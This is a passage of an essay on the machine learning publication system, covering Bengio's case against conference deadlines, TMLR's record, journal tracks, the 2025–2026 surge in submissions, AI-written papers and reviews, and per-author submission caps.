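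A halt would work only if nearly everyone joined. If one group kept publishing while the rest stopped, its papers would face little competition for readers, and its members would have an extra year of publications when they next applied for jobs. This advantage would grow as more of the other groups complied. Conferences could enforce the halt by cancelling a year's meetings, but the vision and language conferences would have to cancel too, and people could still post preprints. Researchers who kept working through the halt would have two years' papers to submit when it ended. Unless they dropped or merged half of them, the next round of submissions would be larger than usual.

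The halt would also hurt newcomers most. A professor with 80 papers can skip a year without much harm, but a student in the last year of a PhD, with one paper accepted and two nearly ready, would have to graduate late or look for work with only one published. Employers could allow for this if they compared only students of the same year, but those students also compete with postdocs who published before the halt. Exempting final-year students would protect them, but it would also give every laboratory a reason to add a final-year student to each paper.

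VentureBeat's report mentions no exemptions and no rule on preprints, and the idea reads more like a provocation than a plan. The article also includes a complaint by Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's ethical AI team, that reviewing and organising had pushed reading and coding into spare time. She did not call for a halt in that complaint.

### Bengio's case against deadlines

Bengio's *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* presents a detailed alternative and includes a message already sent to the NeurIPS board. Bengio also asks readers to consider slow science, the view that researchers should publish less and take longer over each piece of work.

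The name "slow science" comes from a manifesto that the Slow Science Academy (2010), a group of researchers in Berlin, wrote to ask for time to think, digest and misunderstand one another. The manifesto is milder than its reputation, since in its opening lines, printed in Laborjournal, the academy says yes to the constant flow of journal papers and even to science blogs, and objects only that this "cannot be all". Scientific American's hostile reply, *The Slow Science Movement Must Be Crushed*, grants that hurried scientists make mistakes, exaggerate and sometimes commit fraud, but finds the call for more caution before publishing alarming. The Lamarr Institute's *Slow Science*, a 2021 post that applies the idea to machine learning, concedes that the quick success of COVID-19 vaccines seems to count against slow science.

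Bengio's argument starts with deadlines. Bengio's group published at vision and language conferences as well as the three main ones, so it faced a deadline about every two months. Students sometimes came to Bengio two months before a deadline and asked for an idea they could finish in time. This is good evidence that deadlines affect which questions people choose in at least one large laboratory. Lee (2018) had already made the same point in *Submit to journals*. A three-month project that slips to the next deadline still addresses a smaller question than one planned for six months.

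People hurry because of competition as well as deadlines. Bengio describes students rushing to release ideas for fear that someone elsewhere is working on them, and publishing in journals would not remove that fear. Lee considers whether competition would make people publish sooner if there were no deadlines to wait for, but doubts it, since researchers were already in the office past midnight and competing for the same computers.

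Bengio then argues that deadlines produce half-finished papers. Lee lists one year's deadlines as 27 October for ICLR, 9 February for ICML and 18 May for NeurIPS. An author who needed one more week on 18 May had to wait more than five months for the next of the three, so it made sense to submit the unfinished paper. With a journal that takes papers any day, the author could have submitted a week later. Bengio adds that authors often don't fix a paper once a conference has accepted it.

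The incentive is real, but its effect on errors may be small. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found about as many mistakes in papers from TMLR, which has no deadlines, as in conference papers. Extra time might still improve things the checker doesn't measure, such as whether authors run the experiment that would test their explanation.

Bengio's complaint about resubmission has the most support. Authors send a rejected paper from one conference to the next until it gets in, which takes up a lot of reviewers' time. The estimates based on the NeurIPS experiments suggest that decent papers do tend to get in this way, though most weak ones would still fail after three tries. A journal can send a revised paper back to the same reviewers, who then mainly need to check the changes. Two rounds at a journal therefore occupy three reviewers, whereas three conference submissions occupy nine, each reading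 the paper from scratch. This saves the field time only if conferences give up their own reviewing, because otherwise an author whom the journal rejects can submit to a conference.

Bengio also blames deadlines for the shortage of reviewers, because every conference wants the good ones in the same few weeks. Spreading the work over a year would lower the peak without reducing the total. ACL Rolling Review offers a partial test. It reviews papers in several cycles a year, and authors can take a reviewed paper to any conference that uses the system, but submissions still concentrate in some cycles. According to figures collected by Sakai and colleagues, there were 5,813 submissions in June 2024, the cycle before the EMNLP conference, and 488 in August. In 2025 there were 7,916 in May and 1,451 in July.

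The peaks have since grown. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports these numbers:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |

The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers, gave authors with several submissions more papers to review, and apologised for the short notice. They also asked authors to use the quieter cycles. Authors submit at the same time because conferences meet on fixed dates, which they would still do under Bengio's plan. Bengio expected the uncertain length of journal review to blur the deadline, since nobody who submitted on the last possible day could be sure of making a given conference. That might work better with a journal than with fixed review cycles, but people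 could also respond by submitting earlier.

Bengio says the race for papers is "humanly crushing" for students, and gathers that they now write at least 50% more papers during a PhD than students did 20 or 30 years ago. Without deadlines, students would spend fewer nights in the office. Shared computers would also be easier to use. Lee saw them overloaded before each deadline and partly idle for weeks afterwards. But students would still need as many papers, and would no longer have a date after which it is normal to take a week off.

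Bengio complains that the system rewards people for submitting as many papers as possible, but his plan changes who reviews the papers and when, rather than that reward. An author could still send three thin papers to a journal instead of a conference. Journal reviewers could at least tell the author to combine them, which conference reviewers have no time to do. But journals can't control whether hiring committees would value one combined paper above three thin ones.

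### Earlier versions of the plan

Machine learning researchers had argued about changing how they publish since at least 2009. Langford's post *Future Publication Models @ NIPS* (2009) summarises a debate at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, in which one speaker proposed a journal tied to the conference that would accept submissions at any time. VLDB, a database conference, had already moved in this direction. Another speaker suggested that reviewers check only whether a paper is correct, because they agree less about whether it is interesting. A junior researcher replied to the post that spreading out deadlines would be "fantastic", but worried about moving too far from the established model.

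Some speakers in the debate wanted authors to post every paper publicly before review. One participant objected that students who are starting out need to get criticism of early work without having it attached to their names for the rest of their careers. Another thought losing that chance would matter little, since a supervisor should catch a paper that isn't ready before it takes up three reviewers' time.

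ECML PKDD, the main European machine learning conference, introduced a journal track for its 2013 meeting. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (Blockeel, Kersting and colleagues, 2012) describes the plan. Authors could submit every second Sunday. A board of senior researchers would bid for the papers, and each member would review at most about five a year, with four weeks for each. For papers of up to 20 pages, authors could expect an answer within six to eight weeks.

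The board could accept a paper for one of two journals, accept it for the conference proceedings only, ask for changes or reject it. An author who had been asked for changes could resubmit to the ordinary conference track, but the same reviewers would read the paper again. A rejected paper could not enter that track. These rules restricted resubmission within one conference, but a rejected author could still submit elsewhere. Blockeel and colleagues kept the ordinary track and its deadline because they thought replacing it would be too big a step. They noted that if the plan failed, they could abolish the new track.

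Lee's 2018 proposal needed no new organisation. Researchers would post papers on arXiv, submit them to existing journals the same day, and use conferences to meet and discuss unfinished or controversial work. The model was *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), a journal whose authors can present at ACL conferences. TACL gave reviewers one paper at a time and three weeks to review it, which addresses the usual complaint that journals are slow. Lee admitted that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) had not set a deadline for its reviewers.

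Lee thought a few influential papers would be enough to make a journal prestigious and attract more submissions. But a student who sends their best paper to a little-known journal gives up a line on their CV that employers recognise, and gains only if many others do the same. Lipton's moratorium has the same problem in a more extreme form. Lee acknowledged the irony of submitting the proposal to a conference workshop.

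### TMLR and its record

Two experiments followed Bengio's essay. One was *The pre-registration experiment*, a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 that tested a model in which authors submit a paper before they have any results. Reviewers judge the idea and the experimental design, and the authors run the experiment after acceptance. A failed experiment then counts as much as a successful one, so authors have less reason to adjust settings until they get a good result. The organisers hoped this would also stop groups from unknowingly repeating each other's failures. Bengio gave an invited talk there, *Incentives for Researchers* (2020).

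Preregistration suits medical trials because they take years and outsiders can see when they start. In machine learning, someone with a spare computer can run the experiment privately and propose it only once they know it works. Researchers would also still be rewarded for the number of papers they publish, as they would under journal-first publishing.

The other, larger experiment was *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that Raia Hadsell, Hugo Larochelle and Kyunghyun Cho announced at NeurIPS 2021. It opened for submissions in March 2022 with more than 150 action editors, who handle the papers, and 1,500 reviewers (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*). It takes conference-length papers and says it puts technical correctness above "subjective significance" (TMLR, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), much as the speaker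 in 2009 had suggested. It has no quota of acceptances, so a sound paper shouldn't have to go to a second journal.

The founders estimated that they could handle 150 submissions a month. If more arrived, they would close the journal temporarily, because they refused to give reviewers more work or make authors wait longer. They also said they would monitor authors who submitted many papers, in case individual limits became necessary.

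By 2024 it was receiving about 150 a month. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, give these figures for the year:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Action editors | 202 | 418 |
| Reviewers | 2,098 | 2,026 |
| Median days to a decision, short papers | 91 | 97 |
| Accepted, ignoring withdrawals and desk rejections | 66% | 69% |
| Accepted, counting them | 50% | 51% |

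NeurIPS took 126 days that year, so a year-round journal can be faster than a conference. But the number of reviewers had fallen, even though the editors invited every first author to join, and editors often complained that reviewers were slow to respond. Robertson's *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (2026) checked 4,865 submissions against the journal's promise of a decision within five weeks of the third review. The journal missed this target for 82.5% of them, though the median delay was only about ten days. Papers with longer delays were hardly more likely to be rejected, so the delays probably came from waiting for people rather than from harder decisions.

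Submission numbers are more discouraging. TMLR, which accepts half of its submissions and answers within about three months, received about 1,800 papers a year. The following year, NeurIPS received about 12 times as many for a single round and accepted a quarter of them. Most authors preferred the conference even though TMLR offered a better chance of acceptance and a quicker answer. The most likely explanation is that employers recognise a NeurIPS paper and are less sure what a TMLR paper is worth. Because TMLR accepts every sound paper, a committee also can't use acceptance to identify the best ones. TMLR restores some of the ranking by giving certifications to papers that its editors particularly like.

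Some universities might not have counted a TMLR paper. Cho and colleagues recall that institutions in South America and Europe recognise only journals listed in databases such as Scopus. Scopus approved TMLR in January 2025, almost three years after the journal opened.

TMLR would also have to grow a lot to take over the conferences' reviewing. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026. Spread over the year, that is about 2,560 a month, or 17 times TMLR's load in 2024. If each reviewer did the same amount of work as in 2024, the journal would need about 34,500 reviewers. The true number might be lower, because some of those papers were resubmissions that a journal would have handled only once.

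Sakai and colleagues take a similar view of journal-first publishing in their study of invented references. They want language researchers to treat ACL Rolling Review as something like a large journal, and conferences as places to present the papers it accepts. They concede that this wouldn't stop submissions from growing, but think it would give reviewers time to check papers properly. TMLR has itself had to ration submissions, and introduced a yearly quota for each author in 2026.

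### Journal papers at the conferences

Bengio wanted conferences to choose from papers that a journal had already accepted, including work one or two years old that was only now being noticed. Conferences have begun to do this on a small scale. ICLR opened its 2024 meeting to specially certified papers from the journal TMLR, and 75 TMLR papers qualified for the next one. In October 2025, TMLR joined a track shared by all three major conferences.

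NeurIPS accepts journal papers for presentation if they appeared in JMLR or TMLR within about the past two years and don't extend an earlier conference paper. TMLR papers also need a certification. The conference doesn't review the papers again, and it accepts every eligible request until it runs out of room. The papers don't appear in the proceedings, so presenting one doesn't give its authors a second publication.

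ICLR and ICML each set aside 150 places for journal papers in 2026. Even if ICML filled all of its places, these papers would equal only about 2% of those it accepted through its own review. If NeurIPS accepted the same share of its own submissions in 2026 as in 2025, the accepted submissions would outnumber its 88 journal papers about 85 to one.

The track makes journals slightly more attractive, since researchers who publish in them no longer miss the conference. It doesn't reduce the workload of conference reviewers, who still have to read every paper submitted by the deadline. Reducing that workload would require at least one major conference to stop taking direct submissions, and researchers could then submit to the other two instead.

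### Raffel's three venues

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the work of producing a paper. In Colin Raffel's trials, a coding agent given a few existing papers and an outline of the research process could produce a plausible workshop paper in a few hours. His *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (2026) offers three responses, "roughly in decreasing order of ridiculousness".

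The first is a print-only journal. In its purest form, authors would write their submissions by hand, including the graphs, and mail them in. Raffel points out that someone could still copy out an agent's work. But copying a 5,000-word paper at 20 words a minute takes about four hours, so someone with 20 papers would need two working weeks. A rich laboratory could pay somebody else to do the writing. Honest authors would also have to spend time writing by hand, and some people can't.

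Raffel's second idea is a journal in which AI systems review AI-written papers and decide within minutes, for a small fee. Acceptance would mean that a paper meets the basic requirements of research. The journal might draw such papers away from human reviewers, but that depends on whether anyone values its acceptance. If employers did, agents could submit the same paper repeatedly. If reviews were as noisy as today's and each decision were independent, a paper with a 5% chance of acceptance would probably get in within 14 tries, which might take an afternoon. A perfectly consistent reviewer would give the same paper the same decision every time, but an agent could keep rewriting the paper until it passed. The fee would have to be high enough to discourage this.

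Raffel treats the last idea, a retrospective conference, most seriously. It would take no submissions. Instead, a committee would invite people who had published important work in the past year or so, and they could talk about what they were doing now. Raffel says all three ideas might be worth trying for someone who wanted to spend most of their time running venues, which Raffel doesn't want to do.

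Unlike TMLR and the journal track, a retrospective conference would not reward an author for writing more papers unless one of them mattered. It would also need no reviewers in the usual sense. But a committee can nominate only work its members have noticed, and in a field this crowded they are more likely to notice a famous laboratory's paper than a newcomer's. Raffel thinks a year is usually long enough to tell which papers will last, but ICLR's organisers think it often takes several years, by which time a student has already had to find a job.

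## The surge in submissions in 2025 and 2026

The volume of papers that Lipton and Bengio complained about in 2020 has since grown several times over. NeurIPS gained about 12,000 submissions between 2021 and 2025, then another 9,000 in a single year. Other venues grew even faster. Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026) report in *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* that AAAI submissions rose from 12,000 to 28,000 in one year. ICML submissions more than doubled in 2026, according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a summary of a *Nature* feature.

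In the table, the NeurIPS figures come from Arbuzov and colleagues, and those for ICLR 2025 and 2026 from a fact sheet by ICLR.

| Venue and period | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2021 to 2025 | 9,122 | 21,575 | 2.4 |
| NeurIPS, 2025 to 2026 | 21,575 | 30,709 | 1.4 |
| ICLR, 2025 to 2026 | 11,603 | 19,525 | 1.7 |
| ICLR, 2026 to 2027 | 19,525 | about 60,000, probably counting abstracts | about 3 |
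| AAAI, 2025 to 2026 | 12,000 | 28,000 | 2.3 |
| ACL Rolling Review, May 2025 to May 2026 | 7,916 | 17,087 | 2.2 |
| TMLR, time for 500 papers to arrive | about 60 days | 19 days | 3.2 |

### Why reported totals differ

Published totals for the same conference often disagree because submissions drop out at several stages. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR asked authors to register an abstract by 18 September 2026 and upload the paper by 25 September. Some people register an abstract and never finish the paper. Organisers then remove files that are empty, too long or not anonymous, and more authors withdraw after seeing their reviews.

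In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR counts 19,525 valid submissions. The chairs desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 papers received a decision. ICLR accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions, which is the official acceptance rate, and 39% of the papers that received a decision. The unofficial tally in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* is higher, at 19,814, apparently because it includes some papers that ICLR did not count as valid.

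The gap between the counts is wider for NeurIPS 2026. Raffel puts submissions at around 40,000, up from around 20,000 the year before, while Arbuzov and colleagues count 30,709 valid papers in the main track. Raffel's figure probably includes unfinished or invalid entries. Valid submissions rose by 42%, but comparing Raffel's figure with the previous year's valid total makes them appear to have doubled.

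The figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027 needs similar caution. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, posted it on 8 October with a screenshot in which Denny Zhou says the conference had received more submissions than in all previous years combined. The image description gives 55,972 as the number for 2026, but that is almost certainly the total for 2013 to 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a 13 October report by Dalmeet Singh Chawla in *Nature* for their statement that submissions looked set to exceed 60,000.

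ICLR does not appear to have published a count of complete papers. AAAI sent 22,423 of its 28,000 submissions to reviewers in 2026, or 80%, and NeurIPS's count of valid submissions is about 77% of Raffel's figure. If ICLR 2027 loses a similar share, it will have 46,000 to 48,000 papers, about 2.4 times as many as the year before.

### More researchers, more papers each and more second attempts

ICLR notes that much of the growth happened before AI tools could do much of the work. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 24% a year from 2021 to 2025. Chen and colleagues found that the number of papers per professor doubled in about a decade, or grew by roughly 7% a year. If output per researcher grew at the same rate, the number of people submitting grew by about 16% a year and accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase. This estimate is rough because professors' output also rises when they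 take on more students.

The past year's increase is harder to attribute to new researchers, because training one takes years and their number can hardly have doubled between two ICLR deadlines. Either people from outside the field have started submitting, or those already in it are submitting much more, and ICLR's organisers suspect both. They write that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for users who don't know the literature and can't check the claims, and that competition for jobs pushes established researchers to use the same tools to publish more. Reiter suspects that much of the increase at ACL comes from people who need a certain number of papers for their CVs. Neither the organisers nor Reiter measured how much each group contributed to the increase.

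Resubmission magnifies any growth in the number of new papers. If conferences accept a quarter of papers and authors resubmit half of the rejected ones each time, each new paper leads to an average of 1.6 submissions (1 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × 0.5)). If they resubmit 80%, it leads to 2.5. If AI tools made revision so easy that authors went from resubmitting half of their rejected papers to resubmitting 80%, submissions would rise by 56% even if the number of new papers stayed the same.

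A 2025 post on CSPaper, a forum about computer science conferences, estimated that AAAI and NeurIPS had just rejected 23,000 papers that would now be resubmitted, most obviously to ICLR 2026. But ICLR received only 19,525 submissions, many of them surely new, so a large share of the rejected papers must have been held back or sent to other venues.

Authors normally post a paper on arXiv once, however many conferences reject it, so preprint counts help to separate new papers from resubmissions. According to arXiv's own figures, summarised in *No. 028* (Torres, 2026), submissions across all subjects rose from about 9,900 in September 2016 to 40,400 in September 2026, and the AI category grew about sixfold in the last two years. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a total of 42,000 for October, even though arXiv had just limited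 how much each person could submit. Growth on this scale suggests that people are writing far more papers, as well as resubmitting old ones, although some of the increase may come from authors who would once have kept their papers private until acceptance.

### Sending the same work twice

Some authors submit the same work more than once at the same time, which AAAI forbids. Wagstaff and colleagues, who helped organise AAAI's 2026 conference, looked for these duplicates. Some of the papers they found were identical. Others had new wording and a new name for the algorithm but the same results. In what the organisers call "alternative universe" pairs, the same authors proposed two slightly different solutions to one problem and tested both on the same data, but did not compare them with each other. The organisers also found ordinary salami slicing, in which authors split one study into several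 papers.

To find such pairs, AAAI compared its submissions with one another and with those of nine other venues. OpenReview, which handles submissions for many of these conferences, scored the similarity of titles and abstracts for papers that shared an author. GPT-5 then compared the full text of the most similar pairs and rated their overlap from 0 to 5. Three people read the worst cases, and AAAI rejected a reworded paper only if all three agreed that it broke the rules.

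AAAI rejected 141 papers as duplicates, including 57 that overlapped with submissions to NeurIPS. The organisers did not have time to read every suspicious pair, and believe there were probably thousands of duplicates. This estimate is much less certain than the count of 141, because people who work on the same topic naturally write similar abstracts. Three readers checked 21 of the pairs within AAAI that GPT-5 had given the top score, and found violations in only 12. Even 3,000 duplicates would account for less than a fifth of AAAI's increase of 16,000 submissions.

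Inconsistent reviewing gives authors a reason to submit duplicates. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that a paper ranked in the 25 to 50% band has a 26% chance of acceptance, while two disguised versions with independent reviewers have a 45% chance that at least one gets in. A language model can reword a paper within seconds. NeurIPS warns in its 2026 handbook, quoted by Wagstaff and colleagues, that it may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental. When authors withdrew one of two overlapping papers after a warning, AAAI still rejected the other if it confirmed a violation, and some authors protested.

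### How much of the writing AI does

Estimates of AI writing depend on the type of paper and the detector's settings. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, scanned the submissions to ICLR 2026. It classified 1% of the papers as fully AI-generated and found that AI had written more than half the text in 9%, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*.

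NeurIPS found much more AI-generated text in its 2026 track for position papers, which often report no experiments. It required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers checked the submissions with Pangram's software, which divides a paper into passages and flags those it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its text in flagged passages.

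| Share of papers scoring | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers 2025, passages of 250–350 words | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers 2026, passages of 250–350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Position papers 2026, passages of about 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Dataset and evaluation papers 2025, passages of 250–350 words | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Dataset and evaluation papers 2026, passages of 250–350 words | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

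A score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. With long passages, one AI-written paragraph can be enough to flag the human-written text around it. Shorter passages locate AI text more precisely but give the software less text to analyse. The organisers tested both lengths on ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely. All ten scored 100% with the long passages. With passages of about 100 words, none scored 100%, and only seven scored at least 90%. So 28% is probably too high an estimate of the share of papers that AI wrote almost entirely, and 2% is far too low. If the shorter passages detect seven in ten such papers at the 90% threshold, the true share would be about 18% (12.7 ÷ 0.7), though ten test papers are too few for a reliable correction.

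False alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Among 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, published before ChatGPT appeared, all scored below 50%. In a test with ten text samples, the software did not flag text that AI had proofread, translated or heavily copy-edited, but it did flag passages that AI had written from a one-sentence plan.

The organisers used the 100-word passages for their decisions. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without the usual right of appeal, some of them partly on other evidence, such as an author's declaration that they had not used AI. For another 123 papers (12.7%), they asked for proof that the authors had followed the rule, such as a document history with a draft from before AI edited it.

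These shares don't apply to the main conference, where papers report experiments or proofs. The software also can't detect whether AI did the research, since someone may work on an experiment for a year and then have a chatbot write the paper. But the rise within each track from 2025 to 2026 is too large to dismiss, and it coincides with the steepest growth in submissions.

### Reviews by AI

Some reviewers have also used AI to write their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected AI had written some of the reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR 2026. The reviews were unusually wordy and included requests for statistical analyses that are not standard in the field, according to the news site Slashdot. Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's reviews, and Pangram did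 so. It classified 21% of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

ICLR responded that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It also ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-written, so the chairs could check their quality. It did not punish AI use itself, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may use a chatbot only to phrase a sound judgement. In its retrospective, ICLR said it would drop reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flag for poor work, but gave no number.

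Then someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and published the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and reviewers felt pressured to raise or lower their scores. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied and gave each paper a new area chair. The leak was unrelated to the surge, but what followed shows that some people will resort to threats or collusion to get a paper accepted.

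For 2027, ICLR requires reviewers who use a language model for any part of a review to disclose it and to submit their own first assessment and the full record of their exchange with the model. Complaints began as soon as the reviews appeared. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, collected several from social media. One author reported that a reviewer had asked for an explanation of "standard deviation". Another posted two nearly identical reviews and a third that began with a chatbot's greeting. Another author had disclosed AI help with the writing, as the rules require, and received a review that objected mainly to that.

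Some of these posts may be jokes or lack context, and a handful of complaints can't show how common bad reviews are at a conference that needs well over 100,000 reviews. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin makes a more useful criticism in the article, saying that AI reviewers don't distinguish between a paper's limitations and flaws that undermine its conclusions. A language model can list a hundred limitations of any paper, even the best. Authors then have to run experiments that would not change the result. Decisions are expected on 16 December, according to the article.

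### What reviewing costs

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewers spent about 184,000 hours on NeurIPS 2026. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 92 years of one person's work. They multiplied the actual count of 30,709 papers by three reviews per paper, which is the usual practice, and two hours per review, which is their working assumption.

The total is proportional to both the number of reviews per submission and the hours per review. If a careful review takes four hours, the total doubles to about 369,000 hours. ICLR 2026 collected 76,139 reviews, or 3.9 per submission, and at that rate NeurIPS would have needed about 240,000 hours even with two-hour reviews. These figures exclude area chairs' time and the time reviewers spend in discussion. On the original assumptions, about 137,000 of the hours went to papers that NeurIPS rejected. Those hours still served a purpose, since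 someone has to read a paper to reject it, and its authors receive comments.

If the 20,518 reviewers of NeurIPS 2025 had shared the next year's papers, each would have spent only about nine hours reviewing. But many of them also review for other conferences, and the number of reviewers is growing more slowly than the number of papers. ICLR had 18% more reviewers in 2026 than in 2025, but 68% more papers, according to its fact sheet. Slashdot reported that ICLR reviewers had an average of five papers to read in two weeks.

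Writing a paper used to take months, far longer than the six hours a reviewer might spend reading it. Raffel found that a coding agent can now produce a plausible paper in a few hours, so reviewers may spend longer on a paper than its author did. The effort of writing therefore no longer does much to limit how many papers reviewers receive.

Conferences also use AI to improve papers before anyone reviews them. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, describe a tool that gave authors private comments on their drafts between 11 and 18 September, before papers for ICLR 2027 were due. In a survey after an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experiments said it had prompted them to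 run new ones. This should leave fewer mistakes for reviewers to find, but it reduces the number of reviews only if some authors decide not to submit.

### Whether cheap papers weaken the count or raise it

For now, the number of papers employers expect from applicants seems more likely to rise than fall. Employers count acceptances, and these have grown along with submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 (24.5% of submissions) and 7,900 in 2026 (25.7%), so one NeurIPS paper distinguishes an applicant less than it did a year earlier. Employers who compare applicants with one another will end up expecting more papers even if none of them sets a higher threshold. If papers become easy to produce, employers might eventually stop being impressed by them, and researchers would have less reason to write so many.

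*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that fully automated research agents could inflate submission counts. A conference that receives 20,000 serious papers and accepts 25% takes 5,000 of them. If agents add 10,000 papers that reviewers always reject, and the conference still accepts 25% of the total, it takes 7,500 of the serious papers. Their chance of acceptance rises to 37.5%, although the conference's overall acceptance rate is still 25%.

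Publication counts would lose their value if AI helped weak researchers more than strong ones. If a weak applicant goes from one paper to six and a strong one from three to six, evaluators can no longer use the count to tell them apart. Reviewers should prevent this by rejecting the weak papers, but they sometimes accept one. Arbuzov and colleagues put the chance of acceptance for a paper from the bottom half at 5%. At that rate, someone who submits 20 such papers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the decisions are independent. Submitting that many weak papers was hardly worth the effort when each took months.

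Researchers may keep submitting to a conference even after it loses prestige. The China Computer Federation lowered IJCAI in its conference ranking, but according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, this did not make Chinese researchers submit less. IJCAI may still have become less attractive, and growth across the field could have hidden this. Reiter would welcome a drop in prestige at ACL's conferences and proposes simpler reviewing partly because people who only want a line on their CV might then go elsewhere. That might leave ACL's reviewers with less work, but those people would still need papers and would send them to another conference.

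Students also have to guess what employers will want several years from now. Someone who starts a PhD in 2026 may look for a job in 2031, when hiring committees may or may not still count papers. Writing more papers is a fairly easy precaution, and AI is making it easier. Students have little reason to stop until they see employers hire people with short publication lists.

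## Limits on how many papers one author may submit

Authors have little reason to submit fewer papers, so some conferences and journals have begun to limit how many they may submit. Most use a submission cap, a fixed number of papers that one author may send to a venue in one round. TMLR instead gives each author a yearly quota, and a paper uses less of it when it has more co-authors. IJCAI has started charging a fee for submissions.

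A limit can change what people work on only if it is low enough to affect them. A student who can submit freely can expect more acceptances from two good papers than from one better paper. If the student could submit only one, the better paper would be the wiser choice, with a 74% chance of acceptance in Arbuzov and colleagues' model, compared with 51% for a good one. A limit of 20 papers would not affect this student.

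### Flat caps

*Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the caps that AI conferences have set in recent years. ICLR introduced one for its 2027 meeting. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) adds the limit at VLDB, the database conference, and notes that the US National Institutes of Health now accept at most six grant applications per researcher a year. The software engineering conference ICSE announced an early cap, which Le Goues examined at the time in *A reluctant ICSE submission cap post or, an exploration of primary sources* (2016).

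| Venue | Papers per author |
|---|---|
| CVPR and ICCV (vision), 2025 | 25 |
| ICLR, 2027 | 20 |
| VLDB, 2027 | 12 a year, and 2 a month |
| AAAI, 2023 to 2025 | 10 |
| WSDM (web search and data mining), 2021 to 2025 | 10 |
| IJCAI, 2021 to 2025 | 8 |
| KDD (data mining), 2024 and 2025 | 7 |
| ICSE, 2017 | 3 |

ICLR's organisers wanted their cap to stop people from submitting large numbers of careless papers. The cap also limits how many newcomers' papers an established researcher can co-author, which matters because ICLR now restricts papers that have no qualified reviewer among their authors. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. None of them had more than 20 accepted, and many had acceptance rates well below the conference's average.

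The organisers stress that they don't consider 20 reasonable, and find it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to that many papers. Someone who sent 20 papers to each of the three major conferences in a year of 2,000 working hours would have about 33 hours per paper, with no time left for teaching or reading anyone else's work. The organisers chose a high limit because many authors belong to large groups and can't always decide which papers list the head of the group as an author. A stricter rule at short notice might have hurt the junior members of those groups.

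A cap this high removes very few papers. Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, applied hypothetical caps to 11 years of ICLR submissions. For the 2025 conference, they got these results:

| Cap per author | Papers removed, out of 11,672 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 132 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 995 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 5,945 | 51% |

If a cap of 20 had removed the same share in 2026, ICLR would have had about 220 fewer papers and, at 3.9 reviews each, about 860 fewer reviews. Roughly one in 21 of its 18,054 reviewers would have had one less review to write. Submissions still rose sharply for 2027 despite the cap. They might have risen more without it, but probably not by much unless many people had planned to submit papers in bulk, since so few authors were near the limit the year before.

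Li and colleagues probably overestimate the effect of lower caps, because they assume that authors would do nothing to avoid the limit. With a cap of two, many professors would take their names off some of their students' papers, and the conference would still have to review those papers. Authors would send other papers to a different conference. A cap at one venue doesn't reduce the number of papers an author needs for a job, and someone who is over the limit at ICLR can wait four months for ICML.

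If a professor who signs 30 papers a year has hardly read ten of them, a cap of 20 can make author lists more accurate by taking the professor's name off those ten. But if the professor contributed to all 30, the cap leaves a contributor off ten papers, and ten students lose the benefit of a well-known co-author.

ICLR's organisers hope the cap will lead prolific groups to submit only their most complete work. That requires authors to know which of their papers are best. Shah cites evidence from ICML that they can judge this fairly well, but also notes that co-authors don't always agree on the order. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors' rankings of their own papers often didn't match the decisions. In 2026, ICML collected such rankings from authors with several submissions to help find papers that might need more attention from area chairs.

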